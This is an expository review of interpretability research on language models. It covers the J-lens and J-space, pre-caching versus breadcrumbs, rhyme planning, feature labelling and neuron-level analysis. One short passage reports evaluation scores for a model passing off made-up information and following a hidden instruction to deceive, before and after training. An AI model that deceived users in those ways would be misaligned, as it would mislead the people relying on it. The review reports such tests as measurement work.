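Variance measures how much a part of the state changes from text to text, which may have little to do with its effect. This is one reason the 10% figure doesn't show that at least 90% of what a model represents has nothing to do with words. Suppose that, across texts, the toy model's first number varies between −1 and 1 and its third between −10 and 10. The third number then accounts for 99% of their combined variance, even though it has no direct effect on any token's score. Ostrow and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to prove that a direction the J-lens favours can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

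A better way to measure the J-space's importance is to remove it and see what the model can still do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did this on fourteen tasks, using the same ablation as on two-step questions. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as usual at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text. With the strongest ablation, it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, analogies, summaries and writing sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in its hidden states.

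This supports a division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that mostly don't, but the test may understate how much some tasks depend on it. In a sentiment task, the likely next tokens that the ablation spared could include both "positive" and "negative", which are the concepts the model needs. The team also cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The 10% figure may also leave out ideas that take several tokens to write. Adding directions for them could only enlarge the J-space. The oracle lens, which produces short phrases, explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's replies on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because the team first rescaled the activations to even out the variance between directions, but the result still suggests that the limited vocabulary hides some content. In some layers, the autoencoder features most closely aligned with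 the J-space were also amplified more than the J-lens directions, which suggests that single tokens only approximate the directions the model uses.

A larger vocabulary would not necessarily capture how concepts relate to one another. A doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor involve the same concepts, so the same words could appear in both readings. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space records who did what in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the hidden state at the end of a sentence whether a given person was acting or being acted on:

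| Part of the hidden state | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 98–99% |
| State without its J-space part | 95–98% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 59–64% |
| J-space part | 57–59% |

Almost all the information the classifiers could use was outside the J-space, and more flexible classifiers did not change this. But the classifiers may have learned patterns tied to particular pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse. When the team trained them on two pairs and tested them on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, even when the classifiers used the whole state.

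It is less clear whether the models rely on the J-space to assign these roles. Dawlah and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens directions in one layer at the word for the person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99% to 74%, while recall of the people mentioned held up. Random ablations of the same size did little damage specific to the roles. The J-space therefore seems to help this model assign roles, even though a classifier can barely read the roles from it.

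The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. In Gemma-3-12B, the same ablation also hurt recall, so the team couldn't isolate an effect on roles. Attempts to shift roles by steering were also inconclusive because a basic check failed. In all three models, swapping one person's J-lens direction for another's barely changed the answer.

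## Information about words further ahead

A character count and the mark that an induction head attends to both affect words later in the text, so claim (c), that a representation is nothing more than its effect on the next token, is false for them. The claim could still be nearly true of most hidden states if models compute little that doesn't help predict the next token.

### What next-token training rewards

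The training loss is a sum over every position in a text. A hidden state at position 5 affects the loss there, but it can also affect the losses at positions 6, 7 and beyond, because attention heads at those positions can read it. Training therefore favours features that lower the total loss, even if they don't help predict the next token.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for a hidden state into three parts. The direct part comes from the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens whose predictions use that state. The third part, circuit sharing, comes from paths that bypass the state. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may also compute it at positions where it isn't useful.

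They looked for these effects in a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear classifiers could still read those squares from the hidden states better than chance, though less accurately than the squares that mattered. The direct signal had no detectable influence on how the model learned the irrelevant squares, but the other two signals did influence it.

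### Two texts with the same next token

Two texts can have the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the tokens after it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, and an observer sees only the tokens.

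Their simplest example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, as in 011010011. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3 and updates this belief after each digit x:

new b(s′) = Σ b(s) × P(x, s′ | s) / P(x),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that state s emits x and moves to s′.

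Suppose the first digit is 1. It is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and a random digit with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the two cases become equally likely, because the digit after the fixed 1 is random and is 0 only half the time, while the digit after a random digit is always 0. The next digit is then the fixed 0 in the first case and the fixed 1 in the second. The digits "01" are unambiguous because they can only be the fixed pair.

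| Digits so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance that the next digit is 0 | The second | The third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The ideal logits are the same in all three rows, so a hidden state that held only the next digit's probabilities would be the same for all three texts. A network that reads one token at a time and keeps only its latest state would have to store the difference between the texts to predict later digits well. A transformer could instead recompute the difference when needed, because attention still gives it access to the earlier digits. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether transformers store it.

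Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, on two other processes. The first, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the probabilities of the three hidden states, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on the 80% of the data left out of the fit. When the team fitted a map to data with the beliefs shuffled among the texts, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

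Mess3 is a weak test of claim (c), though, because different beliefs in that process also give different next-token predictions. The second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the next bit identically. The team measured how far apart the model placed each pair of beliefs. These distances closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95), but not those between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

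The model kept information that the next prediction didn't need, but spread it across layers. The linear map worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states of all the layers into one vector. It failed on each layer alone, including the final layer, which can drop distinctions that no longer matter. An attention head reads the stream at only one layer, so no single head had the whole belief available in this linear form. The team did not test whether the model uses these beliefs to make later predictions.

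Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used documents closer to ordinary language, in which a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states and influenced the wording. A linear map could read an ideal observer's belief about the current state from the trained model's activations, with some noise. But a control model trained on the eight states equally often could also estimate the current state fairly well after enough tokens. A correct estimate of the current state therefore does not show that a model has learned how the states follow one another.

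### Later words in a single hidden state

In ordinary text, one hidden state often contains enough information to predict several tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model produced the same continuation. To extract as much information as possible, they also trained a prompt of ten artificial token vectors for each layer.

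The trained prompts recovered the model's prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. This accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked in the last layer. Multi-token names did not explain the result, since accuracy on names alone was 44%, 42% and 37% for the three tokens after the next one.

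These figures overstate how much of the later text was in the hidden state. When predicting "York", the model already had "New" in its context. The tests also covered only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident and 26% where it was less than 30% confident.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three recent open models to predict later tokens in general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from overall token frequencies, whichever layer they used.

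How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further along the path.

### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the model didn't compute it to help predict them. For example, after "located in", a representation of New York City helps the model predict "New", and the same representation would help predict "York" even if training hadn't rewarded that. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this explanation the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative, pre-caching, is that the model computes features that are useful only for predicting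 later words.

To separate the two explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot change how the model computes hidden states at earlier positions. Later positions can still use those states, but training does not improve the states for that purpose. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the information about later words.

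They first built a task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and has to output either x or, some of the time, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The easiest solution is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives, although the answer at that position never uses it. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this. When 30% of the answers were sums, their scaled loss was 0.003. Myopic models had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

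On real text, the gap was much smaller. These are the losses of models with the design of GPT-2 small, in nats per token:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. Preparing for later tokens also worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions very little. A model that could read the ordinary model's past states, but was trained only to predict its own next token, had a loss just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

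Wu and colleagues concluded that small models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that what they compute to predict the next word also happens to help with later words. Myopic training, which keeps a model from learning to prepare for later words, hurt performance more in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to much larger models. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare for words far ahead.

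Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap between myopic and ordinary models, with losses of 3.29 and 2.53, in very small models trained on children's stories. Part of the difference may come from the method. Wu and colleagues still let later losses adjust the weights that turn earlier hidden states into attention keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked this too. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. In a separate task that required something like an induction head, myopic models failed completely. An induction head relies on information written by an earlier head. That information doesn't help predict the next token, so without a signal from later positions, training doesn't reinforce it.

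For a model that has already finished training, Rofin and colleagues compared a feature's later and immediate effects. They removed the feature at one position and measured how much each prediction changed, using KL divergence:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction.

In Gemma 2 2B, features with unusually high or low values of Q were more often about code and other formal structure than typical features were.

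The team also trained linear maps from a hidden state to tokens up to five positions ahead. These maps relied less on features with a high Q than on features that mainly affected the next token, so most of the future text that such maps can decode is probably a by-product of predicting the next token. The induction mark is hard to decode as later words, and other features that prepare for later predictions may be too.

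### Planned rhymes

Choosing a rhyme early can help a model write verse, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found features for candidate rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of a line, before the model had started the next one. When they suppressed the leading candidate, the model ended the next line with a different rhyme.

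*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment using the J-lens. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the team swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

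If the swap had only made "light" more likely at the end of the line, the line could have ended with "coming light". The change to "morning" suggests that the model picks earlier words to fit the planned one. However, "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the direction for "light" may have raised the score of "morning" without any plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if a representation causes a specific later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they found features for words such as "accountant" that made the model write "an" instead of "a". The meaning of "accountant" has no connection with "an", so association is an unlikely explanation. This ability increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme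 ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui show that a rhyme that a classifier can read could easily be mistaken for a plan. They gave Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". In the largest model of each family, a linear classifier predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the hidden state at the line break than from states later in the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a first line with a different rhyme sound, and counted how often the model adopted the new sound.

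In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. The line break also contained information about the rhyme, perhaps only because attention had carried it there, but the models didn't use it.

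In Gemma-3-27B, changing the representation at the last word of the first line stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, just as changing the representation at the line break began to affect it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of the transfer of rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried between the two positions changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

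Rhyme planning therefore varies between models, and size alone does not explain the differences. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3 may explain why the rhyme-planning test failed on Qwen 3.6 27B in the replication that Neel Nanda reported in his commentary on the J-lens work.

It is also unclear whether the planned item is always a word. *What's the plan?* identified a feature in Gemma2 9B that was active on words that rhyme with "night" and again at the line break. A lens would show such a feature as a list of rhyming words, but the model may have stored the sound they share rather than a word.

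### What the model might say later

The J-lens includes effects on later positions, and its creators describe each direction as a potential to say a word, now or in the future. This suggests a broader version of claim (c), in which a representation is an adjustment to what the model may say at some point.

In its loosest form, this claim is almost empty, because anything that affects a language model's behaviour must change the probability of some token in some text. The claim is informative only if it means that one fixed list of words describes what a representation does across many texts.

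The most direct evidence for a link between what a model might say and how it behaves comes from a training experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They never trained it on how to act in the original, uninterrupted situations. Its behaviour there improved anyway, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-lens readings before it answered. The team then removed the J-lens directions for such words (lower scores are better):

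| Test | Before training | After training | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off made-up information as real | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the same directions from the untrained model changed nothing, so most of the improvement seems to depend on those directions. The second test is less clear, because removing them also made the untrained model worse, from 0.38 to 0.48.

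Another experiment in the same work shows that the broader claim leaves out information the model uses. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When it was asked to name the part of speech, "adjective" or a related token appeared in its J-lens readings at three positions. When it was asked only for the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but no such token appeared in the readings. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but the lens showed the name of the part of speech only when the model would have to say it.

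Averaging over later positions can also remove information about what comes next. In the table of digits, the chance of a 0 averages exactly 1/2 over the next three digits in every row, so averaging over the cycle doesn't distinguish "01" from "10", even though their continuations are very different. A lens that gave each place in the cycle its own weight could separate them, as Ostrow and colleagues showed for similar processes, but anyone using it would have to know the cycle first.

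*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* showed that J-lens scores do not predict the next few words. A high score for "light" means that the model's internal state would tend to make "light" more likely if the text reached a point where the word fit, which does not happen in most texts.

Some information in a hidden state may not adjust the probability of any word, whether the next one or a later one. A possible example is the rhyme information in Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, since replacing it almost never changed the rhyme the model produced. Circuit sharing is a general reason to expect more such cases, because a model can compute a feature at positions where no later step uses it.

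## Deciding how to describe a neuron or learned feature

A label for a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature can describe the texts that activate it, the tokens it makes more likely, or both. These two descriptions can differ greatly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

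According to Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic, the standard practice is to read the passages that most strongly activate a feature and to project its output vector onto the vocabulary, which gives a list of tokens. Finding the passages requires running the model on a lot of text, and different datasets can lead to different labels. The token list requires no text, but it covers only the feature's direct effect on the output.

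### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence for a label:

| Method | What the labelling model receives |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | Passages on which the feature is most active |
| Vocabulary projection | The 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens for the output vector |
| Token change | The 20 tokens at each end whose logits change most when the feature is amplified on 32 random prompts |

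Token change measures the total effect, whereas projection does not. The team used 9,600 autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For most labels, GPT-4o mini wrote a short description based on the evidence.

The team then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, another model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the team amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with each of two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

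Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from the other two methods generally did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. In Gemma-2, the combined labels scored 6–10 points higher than labels from the best single method.

Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream and 45–50% of the time for units in feed-forward layers. Some of these failures may come from the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. A correct label can also fail if the feature has only a weak effect on open-ended text. The input test, by contrast, is lenient, because a vague label passes if it separates the two sets of sentences even slightly.

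The team also compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one based on activating texts and one based on projection. The labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the projection label was a broader version of the other, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The team considered only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

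Token lists can also help find inputs that activate seemingly inactive features. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders were "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset had activated them. Prompts built from the token lists of 1,850 dead features activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token. Hidden states at the first few positions have unusual statistics, so these activations are weak evidence that the features do anything in ordinary text.

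### Detecting a word without promoting it

A feature's token list can match its activating texts closely and still give a poor idea of its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* measured this with two scores, both based on the twenty tokens at the top of a feature's list. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the listed token that ranked highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, then

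output score = (1 − r/V) × p after amplification − (1 − r/V) × p before.

The factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly how much more probable the best listed token becomes. Two features from Gemma-2 show the contrast:

| | Layer 8 feature | Layer 22 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens | Variants of "primary" | Variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
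| Text under moderate steering | Mentions a teacher | Mentions a girl's messy hair |
| Text under strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

The first feature affects the output probability of "school", apparently because later layers use the feature as a sign that the current word is "primary", which "school" often follows. The token list correctly shows what the feature detects, but it would be wrong to read it as a list of the words the feature promotes.

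Across 6,800 randomly sampled features in two sizes of Gemma-2, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both. Such features can still be meaningful, because both scores depend on matches with the token list, and a feature that directs the attention of later heads may have no relevant tokens to list.

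Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4. This comparison is partly circular because the score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of twenty tokens.

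A separate benchmark, AxBench, gives better evidence because it tests whether steered text expresses a described concept. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Choosing features by their effects therefore helps, but prompting the model still scored higher, at about 1.07.

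Choosing features from their activations alone has the opposite weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several methods and tasks, the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour were not the most effective ones to steer with, although choosing them is common practice.

The gap between detecting and promoting also appears in a model designed to be easy to read. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin trained a transformer whose feed-forward units compute simple combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". Selective detectors made up 78% of the inputs to these combinations, but only about half of the units had outputs that decoded to a category of words, even with a tuned lens. The other units tended to carry abstract concepts in the middle layers. The proportions may differ in ordinary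 models, whose training does not reward selective detectors.

### Where token lists are coherent

Whether a feature's tokens describe its input or its output depends on depth and on how the model is built. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied this using only the weights. An autoencoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is its output vector. They projected the encoder direction through the embedding matrix to find the tokens that should activate the feature, and the decoder direction through the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it should promote.

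A list counted as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had coherent output lists, but the share rose steadily to over 50% at the last layer. Coherent input lists were very common in the first layers and nearly disappeared after the first third of the network.

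In Gemma-2, both kinds of list were most often coherent near the beginning and end of the model. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a direction that represents the current token also gives that token a high output score. This explains how the "primary" feature could have a clear list without promoting the word. In Llama-3.1, which has separate matrices, the unembedding matrix would probably give such an early feature an unreadable list, and the feature's input score would be low even though it detected "primary" perfectly.

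Liu and Deng's percentages depend on their cutoffs. For the output lists, they set the cutoffs at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across depth is more reliable because it barely changed when they moved the cutoffs. They also required similar spelling, which excludes many meaningful lists, probably including the one for GPT-2's food-and-drink neuron.

One experiment tested whether a coherent output list corresponds to a real effect by removing features with such lists on the text that most activated them. Each was compared with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Removing the feature with the coherent list changed the associated token's logit more in 88–100% of pairs. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8–7.1 for features with coherent lists and 0.02–0.13 for the others. This is strong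 evidence that coherent lists correspond to real effects, but the experiment compared only the size of the changes, not their direction.

They also projected decoder directions through the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. Features played the largest part in attention in the middle layers, where coherent output lists are also least common in Gemma-2. So if a feature in those layers has an incoherent list, that is a reason to check whether it affects attention.

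### Labels that follow a feature through later layers

An unreadable list may also become readable once it includes what later layers do with the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) built this into *Query Lens*. Each later attention or feed-forward block has a matrix of derivatives, J, which gives the change in what the block writes for a small change in what it reads. For a feature followed by two blocks, the change in the final stream is

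(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v,

where v is the feature's output vector and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the direct effect, the next two pass through one block each, and the last passes through both. The logit lens keeps only the first term. Query Lens keeps them all and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix.

For one feature in layer 1, the logit lens listed fragments such as "anwhile", "aping" and "theless". Query Lens listed "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which suggest travel documentaries. Lee and colleagues found similar improvements for other features in GPT-2 small, two small Gemma-3 models and Qwen-3-1.7B. But a coherent list can still be wrong, so these lists need the same checks as any other.

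The method resembles the J-lens but takes the derivatives from a run on a particular text, so it can show an effect that the J-lens's average would cancel. It can also miss an effect that only a larger change would trigger. Suppose a feature writes (0, 0, 1) in the toy model and is followed by the late neuron, which is active when the third number exceeds 2 and then adds twice the excess to dog's logit:

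| Third number at the start | Logit lens score for dog | Query Lens score for dog | Change in dog's logit after adding (0, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

In the first row, a tiny change leaves the neuron inactive, so Query Lens finds nothing. Amplifying the feature shows that it can promote "dog", but this matters only if the feature reaches that strength in real text.

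A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the encoder direction. It lists the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation if they replaced the current input token. This labels the feature by its inputs without searching a large dataset, and it accounts for the layers between the input token and the feature.

Lee and colleagues also propose that different blocks read different parts of a feature's vector, each through its own small set of dimensions. If so, one feature could have a different meaning for each block that reads it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures a feature's effect on the logits separately in each text and distinguishes features with a reusable effect from those whose effects are too scattered for a simple summary. A list of promoted words suits only the features with a reusable effect.

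### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from such neurons. His essay attributes the most famous confusing neurons, found in an early image model, to faults in that model's architecture and to weak tools. It proposes that most neurons in modern networks can be understood directly.

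In November, two studies tested the idea on language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to read the output vectors of neurons. Its main example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Described by its inputs, the neuron combines two unrelated subjects, but its output does the same thing in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

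Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that many neurons whose inputs look confusing have simpler outputs. The result should carry less weight for concepts that the J-lens reads poorly, such as syntax or a character count.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, in tests that included moving outputs from one layer to another. This may still be compatible with the drift between layers measured by Belrose and colleagues, who compared how whole hidden states vary. Those patterns of variation could change with depth because different neurons are active, even if each direction kept its meaning.

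Removing a fact usually required changes to many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. A correct label for a single neuron can therefore describe only a small part of how the model reaches its answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers treat a neuron as a steering vector that the text switches on and off. They chose neurons by combining the passages that activate them, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

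In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire define a neuron's role by its connections. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. Others had a few modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

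The two accounts could describe the John neuron differently. The neuron has one output vector, so its token list is the same for the password tool and the Gospel. Tigges and colleagues might still assign it two modes if different earlier neurons activate it in the two cases, or if different later neurons use its output. The output-based label would still be right, but it wouldn't show this difference.

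Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them. A judge model given a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is usually about something else. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

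In an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, strong activations mattered most. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far this last result extends. In 23 open models, the author measured how many neurons had to remain on each token to keep the increase in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Counts rose with size in the other three families too. The model that Goodfire tested also has an expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. With that expert included and all active neurons ranked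 together, it needed 12% of them.

These counts mean that an accurate account of one prediction could involve a great many neurons, and the number grows with model size. They are still consistent with the claim that single neurons have simple descriptions.

### Testing a description of the John neuron

Shone and Dunlap's diagram of the neuron shows two prompts that activate it, the token it adds, and the sign of its activations. A full test of the label "adds John" would require five kinds of measurement. The outcomes below are hypothetical unless they come from the diagram.

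The first step is to collect texts that activate the neuron. Llama's neurons have gates, and this one's activations are negative when its gate is open, so it adds the opposite of its stored output vector w. A search for its highest positive activations would find the wrong texts. The sample should also include moderate activations, since the strongest ones may be unusual. The label would lose support if the neuron were often active where "John" could not plausibly come next or soon after, or if the texts shared only something structural, such as the start of a list. If the neuron were inactive before most other Johns, such as John Lennon, the label would need to specify the contexts in which it applies.

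The next step is to project −w with both the unembedding matrix and the J-lens. Projecting w by mistake would put "John" at the bottom of the list instead of the top. If the label is right, John's score should stand out more than the top score of a random vector. If the scores of a random vector followed a bell curve, the highest of Llama's 128,256 would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average, so a top score of that size would not by itself support the label. Real token vectors are related to one another, so a better baseline is the distribution of top scores for many random vectors with the same mean and spread as the layer's real output vectors. A score for "John" within that range would count against the label, as would a list in which "John" appeared among unrelated words with similar scores. If only the J-lens ranked "John" highly, the neuron would probably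 act through later layers.

The third step compares the direct effect with the total effect on John's lead over a plausible rival, such as "Luke" for the Gospel. Both effects should be measured against the same baseline, such as the neuron's average activation over other texts. In logits, the results might be:

| Direct effect on John's lead | Total effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | The label describes most of the effect |
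| 0.6 | 0.1 | Later components cancel most of it |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | The neuron promotes "John" mainly through later components |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | The neuron makes "John" less likely overall |

The last row would rule out "makes John more likely" as a description of the neuron for these prompts, even if the token list were clear. The second row needs a check for self-repair. It also matters to compare "John" with several rival names, because a neuron that raised "Luke", "Mark" and "Matthew" as much as "John" would be promoting biblical names in general.

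A change in confidence could be mistaken for support for "John", so the test for entropy neurons applies here too. A drop in entropy is compatible with the label, but the label would be doubtful if freezing the final normalisation's divisor removed most of the effect. Layer 28 is not the last layer, so later components should stay frozen throughout this test to isolate the role of normalisation.

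Path patching can then identify the later components that use the neuron's output. It should include later positions, since the neuron might help the model write "Ripper" after "John". A large effect through attention queries or keys would be evidence against a purely word-based description, because the neuron would be changing which positions the model attends to. Comparing the two prompts would also show whether the same components use the neuron's output in both, which would help determine whether the neuron has one mode or two.

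The description should include the context, the sign of the activation, its effect and the route by which it has that effect, as far as the evidence supports them. The diagram supports "adds 'John' through negative activations, on prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel". If the other measurements agreed with the label, the description could add "mainly by raising John's logit directly". If they showed that the neuron acted mostly on attention or confidence, the description should give that effect first and present "John" as what the vector resembles.

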